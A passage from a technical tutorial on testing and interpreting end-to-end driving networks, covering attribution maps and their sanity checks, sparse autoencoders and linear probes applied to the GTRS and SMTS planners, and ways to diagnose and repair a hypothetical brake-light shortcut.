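where wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. Variants of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different LRP maps, which is an obvious drawback when comparing networks.

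In a transformer, engineers can also display the attention weights, which determine how much each image position contributes when a layer updates a vector such as the query in SMTS. The weights for one update add up to 1, so more attention to the car ahead means less for everything else. The weights do not show what information the layer takes from a position or whether later layers use it.

### Salient objects in NVIDIA's steering network

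NVIDIA applied a still simpler method to PilotNet, the steering network it had described in 2016. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarged the average from the top layer, multiplied it by the average from the layer below, and repeated this down to the image. Only regions with strong activations in every layer stay bright in the final mask. These masks highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, and on a street without lane lines they highlighted the parked cars. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained nothing like it.

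The team then tested whether these regions controlled the steering. They selected all pixels above a threshold in the mask, expanded the selection by 30 pixels, and shifted only those pixels sideways. They also shifted only the remaining pixels, and then the whole image. Over 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large when they shifted the selected pixels as when they shifted the whole image, and much smaller when they shifted the remaining pixels.

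This is better evidence than a plausible picture because the team changed the input and measured the response. But the 30-pixel margin includes much of what surrounds each object, and the team did not report shifting random regions of the same size for comparison. The mask also uses no gradients and leaves out the last three layers, which turn the features into a steering command. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get the same mask even if one steered left and the other right. In a planner such as SMTS, whose image network stays fixed during training, a mask built only from that network's activations would be the same under every training recipe.

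PilotNet has since changed. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a version that outputs a trajectory, so repeating the shift test would require choosing one number from that trajectory.

### Tests with randomized weights

An attribution map is useful for comparing two networks only if it depends on their weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures.

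Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, disputed this in *A Note about*. They repeated the test on handwritten digits and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis, which dropped the signs of the scores and included black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and score zero for any network when the baseline is black. With the signs kept, the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and randomized networks fell to zero. Without signs, but with black pixels excluded, it settled at about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gives about the same correlation, because the formula contains the image as a factor. They did not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy.

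The original group answered with a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). One test randomized the layers from the output downwards. Another compared a normally trained network with one that had memorized randomly shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomized and that resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once, as the defenders had said, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers. An engineer who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the network had lost much of what it had learned.

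Later papers questioned what the test measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that pure noise would score very well, since two independent noise maps are never similar. They also showed that randomizing upper layers leaves many strong activations in place, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure. In their occlusion tests, which cover parts of the image and measure the change in output, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the gradient methods that score best on the randomization test.

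Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. The randomization test is therefore useful for finding methods that ignore the weights, but not for ranking the rest. The test also works beyond image classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects.

### Tests that delete pixels

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion test on 200 images of hand signs. The area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for removal in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for removal in random order (lower is better). Randomizing the classifier's last stages made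 the maps almost uniform. Grad-CAM passed both controls here, but each cell of its map covered 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate one finger from the next.

Researchers run the same tests on attention. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports that its maps for a vision-language model do as well as or better than raw attention, Grad-CAM and several other methods.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scores depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted or the correct class. Filling a region with a fixed colour can lower the output just because the network was not trained on such images. Earlier work that the paper reviews avoided this by retraining networks without the highest-scoring pixels, and several methods then did little better than random rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that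 some criteria are too easy to pass. For example, Integrated Gradients automatically passes a check that the attributions add up to the change in output.

### Finding planted faults

The most relevant tests for an engineer start with a network that has a known fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. It reached 97% accuracy on backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal mask that covered only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on a similarity index where 1 means identical, and the other two scored below 0.1. Most of the maps showed the fault, at least to someone who knew what to look for.

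Other faults were harder to see. The team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Guided backpropagation and some LRP variants also failed to reveal that the upper layers of a network had lost their trained weights.

In the same study, 54 people used a model's predictions and maps to rate whether they would recommend it for sale. They were unsure about the model that relied on backgrounds. They clearly rejected other faulty models, but mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Looking for wrong predictions would not help the invented team much, since its new recipe looks slightly better on recorded drives.

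In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then tested whether maps help users who do not already suspect the spurious feature. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of a training set. They counted a network as relying on the feature if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

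The table shows how closely the maps matched a mask of the tag alone, on images that contained the tag.

| Task | Gradient, network relies on tag | Gradient, normal network | Integrated Gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated Gradients, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

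The attribution maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient matched the tag better in the normal network than in the one that relied on the tag. A highlighted region is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

On images without the tag, plain gradient maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The team concluded that such maps would not alert a user to an unknown fault. The maps did differ, however, and comparing two normal networks would show how much of that difference comes from retraining alone.

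The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Those who did not know about the possible spurious features failed to reject the faulty models conclusively with any method. Among those who did know, only the users of TCAV, which measures how strongly an output responds to a user-defined concept, rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious features. It compares explanations from networks with and without the feature. A driving team's old and new networks form a similar pair, but the team doesn't know in advance that they differ in only one feature.

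### Why maps from two models are hard to compare

Most software scales each map to the same brightness range, which removes the magnitude of the attributions, as Sundararajan and Taly noted. Suppose Integrated Gradients attributes 2.0 m/s² of planned braking to the car ahead and 0.5 m/s² to the road in one network, but 0.8 and 0.2 m/s² in another. Dividing each map by its highest value gives 1 and 0.25 for both, so the pictures look identical although the second network plans much weaker braking. Engineers can see the difference by comparing the sums over a region in their original units.

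Visual similarity between maps can also be meaningless. In the 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues gave images of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation of their pixels was practically zero.

Attribution maps can also differ between training seeds. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites findings that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, give unstable results when a network is retrained with another seed. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which explained predictions about students, changing the model's seed altered the scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed. Recomputing the map many times for one network is therefore of little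 use for judging the training recipe.

Hyperparameters can themselves change a model's explanations. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolated this effect by using logistic regression, which has only one solution for each strength of regularisation, and a deterministic version of SHAP. Any variation in the explanations therefore had to come from the hyperparameter setting. In deep networks, the random seed can also change the explanations, so a team has to compare the difference between recipes with the difference between seeds.

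Comparing rankings of image regions may be more stable than comparing individual pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into a grid, ranks the cells by attribution, and correlates the rankings between models. These correlations stayed stable across seeds, although individual maps can vary. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 text classifiers with different seeds, kept those with similar accuracy, and compared explanations only for texts they all classified the same way. A driving team could similarly start with frames on which all its networks plan the same braking, so that differences in output do not affect the maps.

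Even a stable map shows only where the influence comes from. Motzkus and Bernhard criticise saliency methods in driving for this and add that the maps highlight only the most prominent of several factors. Low resolution makes the problem worse. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a distance of 40 m, a lamp 20 cm wide covers 1,000 × 0.2 / 40 = 5 pixels, and a car 1.8 m wide covers 45. A 16-pixel Grad-CAM cell that contains the lamp therefore also contains part of the car's body.

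### A protocol for the invented case

These results suggest a procedure for comparing maps from two recipes:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the output, the image region, and the result that would count against the hypothesis before computing any maps.
2. Choose frames that contain the suspected feature and matching frames that do not. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map for the output that the feature should affect.
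3. Use the same method and baseline for every network, and add up the signed scores in the region without rescaling them. Average over the frames for each network, then compare the five old networks with the five new ones.
4. Repeat the calculation with randomized weights. If the region still stands out in the same way, the map may reflect the shape of the image more than anything the network learned.
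5. Edit the highlighted region realistically and measure the response. Edit a region of the same size elsewhere as a control.

In the invented case, the maps from both recipes highlight the rear of the stationary car. The team would expect this if the new networks rely on the brake lights, as the brake-light hypothesis says, and the old networks recognise the body of the car, because the lamps are part of the same region. Replacing the whole rear with empty road does not show which feature a network uses, because it removes both.

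To address this, the team can take a frame with lit brake lights and use the same frame with the lamps off as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. All the attribution then falls on the pixels that differ, and by completeness it adds up to the change in planned braking between the two frames. But the team could get that number without a map by running the network on each frame and subtracting, and the painted brake lights had already provided this kind of evidence in closed loop. The map's remaining use is to point to the lead car as the place to edit, which would have saved time if the team had started without a hypothesis.

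## Finding and changing internal features of a driving network

An attribution map can highlight the rear of a stationary car, but it cannot separate the brake lights from the body around them. The network may still represent the two as separate features, each with its own direction in a layer's activations. If engineers can find the direction for lit brake lights, they can weaken it without changing the rest of the activations and measure whether the network still outputs a plan to brake.

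Single neurons rarely provide such a direction, because superposition mixes the features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same problem in a robot's control network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate the mixed features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that engineers train on the activations of one layer of a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. They first choose the layer. Motzkus and Bernhard look for one that combines all the planner's inputs, feeds directly into its output, and gives a vector of moderate length, such as 256 numbers. In GTRS they chose the vector that the planner computes for every candidate trajectory just before the scoring module. Gagvani and colleagues used the query of SMTS, a vector of 384 numbers. They trained one SAE on it after each of the four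 transformer blocks and mainly analysed the last SAE.

For an activation vector x, the SAE computes a list of feature strengths z and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx + b))

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder, in the first line, computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction, a column of D, and adds up the results.

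Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary has five features, and k is 2. If the encoder computes (0.2, 3.0, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9), TopK leaves (0, 3.0, 0, 1.5, 0). With directions of (1, 0) for the second feature and (0.6, 0.8) for the fourth, and c = 0, the reconstruction is

3.0 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 1.2)

If the real activations are (4.0, 1.0), the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Training minimises the average of this error, called the reconstruction loss. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x).

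The SAE can use only k features to describe each input, so it does best with directions that recur across many inputs. Researchers hope these directions correspond to things a person could name, but the loss doesn't require it.

A feature that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and would stay inactive permanently. Gagvani and colleagues count a feature as inactive after 500 updates without use. They then apply AuxK, a method from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that trains the inactive features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gives them a gradient again (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). AuxK removed almost all inactive features in the 2024 experiments, but in the last SMTS block, 44 of the 384 features still never activated on a validation scene. Motzkus and Bernhard instead add a loss term that raises the values of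 inactive features before TopK until some are large enough to be kept.

### Naming features and measuring their effect

SAE features are numbered but not named, so engineers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for an aircraft classifier, using the 50 strongest image patches for each feature. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but also to the area around the engines, and only on Boeing 737s, so it could represent landing gear or one type of aircraft. Similarly, if the 50 frames that most strongly activate a driving feature all show lit brake lights, the feature might represent the lights themselves or queues of traffic at night. Finding frames with lit brake lights where the feature is inactive would help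 distinguish the two possibilities.

A feature can be highly active and still count against the action the network chooses. In one GTRS scene, Motzkus and Bernhard found high activation in feature 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns. The planner drove straight on, and the feature counted against that trajectory.

Measuring a feature's effect requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces an internal value while the network runs and records the change in the output. Motzkus and Bernhard replace the strength of feature i with its average over the dataset, z̄ᵢ:

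effect of feature i on output h = average over inputs of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

Here f_h(z) is output h computed from the feature strengths z. If planned braking falls from 3.0 to 1.8 m/s² on a frame, the effect on that frame is 1.2 m/s². Taking the absolute value discards the direction, so a feature that adds 1.2 m/s² on half the frames and subtracts 1.2 m/s² on the other half scores the same as one that always adds it. A team investigating late braking should keep the sign of the effect.

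Exact patching needs a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the features from one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient with the size of the replacement:

(∂f_h/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Motzkus and Bernhard use this estimate to select candidates and then patch those exactly.

The replacement value can also come from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) copies activations from one sound recording into a network's run on another and checks whether the score for "vacuum cleaner" rises. A driving team could copy a feature's strength from a frame with the brake lights off into the network's run on the same frame with them on. Two simpler interventions are suppression, which sets a feature to zero, and steering, which raises or lowers it by a chosen amount.

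*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the choice of inputs, the size of the patched part and the output measure. The SAE also introduces error, because the network receives the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. Sharma therefore compared each suppression with two controls, one that passed the activations through the SAE without suppressing anything and one that suppressed a random feature.

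### Features in GTRS and iPAD

SAEs have only recently been applied to end-to-end driving, and both teams that have published on the subject claim priority. In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard knew of no other concept-based method for the internal activations of such models. In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues believed they were the first to apply these techniques to end-to-end driving policies. *Words in Motion* (2024) had used SAEs on transformers that forecast how road users will move, a related task that does not include controlling a car.

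Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 SAEs on the planner GTRS and measured its extended NAVSIM score (EPDMS) with each one inserted. Ego correlation measures how well single features track the car's speed, acceleration and route command (1 is perfect).

| SAE type | Features | Active per input | Explained variance | Ego correlation | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | – | – | 0.524 |
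| TopK | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| TopK (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.080 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.56 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.62 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.72 | 0.508 |
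| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.79 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 90.5% | 0.54 | 0.238 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains each nested subset of its features to reconstruct the activations on its own, so that small subsets capture general patterns. An archetypal SAE restricts its feature directions to weighted averages of real activations.

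Inserting the chosen SAE lowers the planner's score by about 5%, even though the SAE explains 99.5% of the variance in the activations. Better reconstruction does not reliably improve driving. For example, doubling the TopK dictionary from 64 to 128 features raised the explained variance but lowered the score from 0.485 to 0.418. GTRS ranks thousands of candidate trajectories and follows only the top one, so a small error in the activations may be enough to change which one it selects.

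The score of 0.552 is stranger, since a perfect reconstruction would leave the planner's score at 0.524. Some reconstruction errors apparently improved its choices by accident. Any later gain from changing a feature must be distinguishable from these side effects.

The training data also affect which SAE is suitable. NAVSIM includes several moments from the same drive and the same places on different dates, so a large dictionary can memorise scenarios. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that this is why the archetypal versions did badly. To test for memorisation, they trained simple classifiers on the feature strengths, held out entire drives, and lowered an SAE's rating if its features made individual scenarios easy to identify. The 50 frames where a feature is strongest could also come from a few drives, so an engineer naming features should take only one frame per drive.

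GTRS predicts each part of the NAVSIM score with a separate output, so Motzkus and Bernhard could trace features to particular outputs. Several features that responded to a car ahead influenced all of these outputs. One of them, feature 58, affected the predicted traffic-light compliance. The researchers attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often means the planner is approaching a junction. When they repeated the analysis with trajectories likely to hit the car ahead, the same features influenced the collision outputs much more strongly, as they should.

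It is unclear whether the traffic-light link causes mistakes. The analysis used the ten strongest frames for each feature, and GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 on traffic lights, so the benchmark had almost no errors to explain. Also, a high output only means that the network detected no sign of a violation, which is normal when there is no traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore recommend studying the frames with the lowest scores.

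Researchers removed one input at a time from iPAD, a planner that repeatedly refines a set of candidate trajectories. Removing the rear camera did not change the feature activations, and the output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. This test does not require an SAE, and a team could run it after every retraining to check whether the new network has stopped using an input.

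Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed three GTRS features. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

| NAVSIM measure | SAE inserted | Features 177, 59 and 71 suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.4963 | 0.5926 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
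| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The gain is 0.096 over the planner with the SAE, 0.069 over the unmodified planner and 0.041 over the best SAE variant without suppression. This is larger than the accidental improvement, but the paper gives no result for suppressing three random features. The car also became more cautious and lost 0.10 in progress. NAVSIM may understate the harm from this caution on longer routes, as with the cautious planner SafeDrive.

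### Features in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues grouped the SMTS features by how often they were active on the same validation scenes. They kept the 258 features that were active on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, linked pairs with a correlation of at least 0.35, and got four groups. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, so the overall figure is high largely because of the straight scenes.

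The team did not use the instruction to form the groups, but the instruction is a planner input that goes directly into the query. The result therefore shows that the SAE preserved a known input, which is a useful check, but not that it extracted new information from the image. The same applies to speed, which separates the two groups for driving straight. The number of groups also depends on the correlation threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the features merged into one group, and at 0.40 there were six groups.

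To measure how much the image affects feature strengths, the team ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories, one stopped and one at a steady 5.96 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variance in feature strengths each input explained.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with other inputs | 18.5% |
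| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction and history combined | 16.9% |

About a third of the variance thus involves the image, so the features do not merely copy the other inputs, but the remaining two thirds would be there whatever the camera showed. The shares would change with other motion histories, and a feature with little variance can still have a large effect on braking. The calculation could still be used to compare recipes. If the share due to motion history rose after retraining, the team would have reason to check whether the network had started to continue the car's own motion instead of responding to the scene.

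The next experiment changed the image and kept the other inputs fixed. An image-editing model produced 615 edited scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one example, turning the light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. But the editor sometimes made unintended changes. One failed edit added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars, so a change in the features could have had several causes. In another scene, a clearly visible stop sign shortened the planned path only slightly.

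Gagvani and colleagues also steered each feature separately on the 64 scenes where it was strongest. They raised its strength in three steps, rebuilt the query and ran the rest of the planner. Feature 137 gave the most reliable control over braking. The largest step increased planned braking in every scene, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. This feature belongs to the group for fast, straight driving, so an engineer who named it after that group would probably not expect it to increase braking.

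A feature's response to a scene only weakly predicts its effect on driving, so a team has to measure both. For example, a feature that becomes stronger when a light turns red would be expected to increase braking when raised by hand. Among the features that responded most to edits that call for stopping, the sign of the response matched the sign of the effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variance in the other. The paper describes the agreement as moderate, but a correlation this low is weak.

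The paper's last test used the SAE to improve the planner. A small added network, the adapter, took the feature strengths, the candidate trajectories and their scores, and corrected the scores. This reduced the average displacement error by 3.44%. The reduction was 2.74% when the adapter used the original query instead of the SAE features, and 2.86% when it used a new encoder of the same size trained for the task. For an error of 1.40 m, the SAE version's reduction is 4.8 cm, about 1 cm more than with the original query. The paper gives one result per version, with no spread over seeds, so the 1 cm difference could be run-to-run variation.

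All the SMTS experiments were open-loop, so they show how changing a feature alters a plan but not how the car would then drive.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

Gagvani and colleagues trained their SAEs with a single random seed. In language models, changing the seed can change many of the features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order, then matched the features in each pair. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so such a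 description does not show that a feature would reappear with another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging picture. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and estimated for each feature

reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a feature of cosine similarity ≥ 0.7) / (number of other SAEs)

The average was about 0.75, and most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. In a driving network, one SAE might have separate features for distance and lamp brightness, while another has two features that each mix both.

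Feature stability also depends on the SAE's settings. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with smaller dictionaries, so the driving SAEs, which have 256 and 384 features, should agree more than larger ones. But the SMTS SAE has only as many features as the query has numbers, so if the network stores more features than that, some must share a direction.

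An SAE is most likely to miss features for rare hazards. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features, and TopK, the type used in both driving papers, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE trained on a driving network could therefore have high explained variance and still have no feature for a stationary car with its lamps off.

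The same study compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On language models, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A driving team should also train a partly random SAE. If its features look as meaningful as those of the ordinary SAE, the names given to the ordinary features are weak evidence.

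### Linear probes as a simpler alternative

When engineers already know which property they are looking for, they can train a linear probe on labelled frames. The probe predicts, for example, whether the car ahead has its brake lights on:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the activation vector, and training finds the weights w and the constant b. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of such probes without known labels.

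The evidence on whether probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work better is mixed and comes from language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting properties. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour. A probe is the obvious first choice for a property with labels because it takes less work. An SAE is more useful when nobody has thought to look for the property.

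*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies probes throughout such models to find where visual information is available. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out, so an intervention is needed to test whether the network uses it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered the internal prediction for a nearby vehicle in three driving networks, then used a probe to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases. This suggests that the predictions influence planning, although the experiments measured the change with a probe and not from a driven path.

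A team with pairs of frames that differ only in the brake lights can get a direction even without training a probe. It subtracts the average activations with the lamps off from those with the lamps on and divides the result by its length to get a direction u. To remove the lamps' contribution along u, it computes

x′ = x − (x · u − a) u

where a is the average of x · u with the lamps off. For u = (0.6, 0.8), x = (4, 3) and a = 0.8, x · u is 4.8. The formula subtracts 4u = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −0.2), whose value along u is 0.8. If this simple edit changes braking as much as suppressing an SAE feature does, the SAE adds little for this hypothesis.

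### A proposal for comparing two recipes

Neither driving paper compares two training recipes. The following procedure is a proposal that combines their methods with the work on stability, and it has no published test on driving networks:

1. Run the same frames through every network from both recipes. Use many different drives and include pairs of frames that differ only in the suspected feature.
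2. Train at least three SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of each network, and keep the features that reappear. Within one network, cosine similarity can identify them because all its SAEs describe the same neurons.
3. Match features between networks by correlating their strengths over the shared frames. Cosine similarity is meaningless here, because the neurons of two networks do not correspond.
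4. Measure how well features match between networks from the same recipe. Only differences beyond that level can be due to the settings.
5. Suppress the matched feature in each network and record the change in planned braking in m/s². Repeat this with random features of similar strength and with the SAE inserted but nothing suppressed.
6. Treat each network as one observation and compare the two groups.

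For ten networks, step 2 requires training 30 SAEs. With 384 features and 384 activations, each SAE has about 295,000 weights, so this should take far less computing than training another planner. A crosscoder could replace the matching in step 3, but it has its own biases towards shared or exclusive features.

A network may have a feature even when no match is found, because its SAEs may have split the feature or merged it with another. The team can use a linear probe to check whether the information is present in the network's activations. They should also compare how features affect braking rather than how strongly they activate, since the scale of activations can differ between networks.

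### Suppressing the brake-light feature in the invented case

The hypothetical team follows this procedure and finds a matching feature in all ten networks. The feature responds most strongly to frames with lit brake lights, and its response weakens when the team switches the lights off in otherwise identical frames. Suppressing the feature on frames with a stationary car and lit brake lights changes planned braking far more in the new networks than in the old ones. The two controls have little effect in either group.

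Networks from both recipes therefore detect brake lights, but the new networks depend on them more to brake. A probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because it would have found brake-light information in all ten networks. The old networks presumably also use other evidence, such as the distance to the car. If so, suppressing a distance feature should affect the old networks more than the new ones.

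The team can also raise the feature to its usual level for lit lamps on frames where the stationary car's lamps are off. If the hypothesis is right, the new networks should plan to brake earlier, much as they did when the team painted brake lights onto the cars. The team should then run both interventions throughout whole simulated drives. Suppressing the feature is useful here only as a test, since it removes the cue that the new networks use to stop in time.

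## Repairing the model and confirming the cause

A repair has to give the invented team's new networks a cue for braking that does not depend on lit brake lights. A narrow repair can also test the diagnosis, because the networks should still brake late if the repair targets the wrong cause.

### What counts as a confirmed cause

An engineer can reasonably call a cause confirmed when three conditions hold:

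1. Changing the setting, with everything else fixed, reproduces the behaviour in networks trained with several seeds.
2. Editing the proposed feature, in the input or inside the network, accounts for most of the difference in behaviour between the recipes.
3. Undoing the setting, or removing the network's reliance on the feature, restores the old behaviour on scenarios that played no part in the search.

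If two settings interact, "the setting" means the combination. If a setting passes only the seed test, the team knows that it caused the change but not how, so they can't predict where else it will do harm. A feature that passes only the intervention test may matter just as much under the old training recipe. A repair that works only on the routes where the team found the problem may be overfitted to those routes.

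### What each repair needs and risks

| Repair | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the setting | The old recipe or the old weights | Losing what the new recipe improved |
| Add or reweight data | Scenes that contradict the spurious feature | New errors in other scenes |
| Train the new model to agree with the old | The old network's outputs | Lower accuracy on new material |
| Average the weights of several networks | Networks in the same valley of the loss | A network that no longer works |
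| Combine the outputs of several networks | Enough computing power in the car | Keeping faults that all of them share |
| Retrain the last layer | Useful features in the frozen layers | No help if the feature is missing |
| Suppress an internal feature | A feature with a known effect | Side effects on other behaviour |

Reverting the hyperparameter change is the quickest repair, and reverting part of it may be enough. If the hypothetical team enlarged the batch to train faster, it can keep the larger batch and restore only the old learning rate, which raises the slice's score from 60% to 80%. Going back to the old network would also bring back its failures on the 11 routes that only the new one passes.

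Reweighting uses the data the team already has. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames with a stationary car ahead show unlit brake lights. For lit and unlit cars to count equally, each unlit frame needs 19 times the weight of a lit one. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contain is

effective number of frames = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,900² / 19,000 = 190

The 1,000 frames are then equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones, and the network may memorise the 50 heavily weighted frames. Training on new scenes avoids this but can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. For example, Klingner and colleagues' larger dataset reduced pedestrian collisions but made the car get stuck more often.

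### Training the new model to agree with the old one

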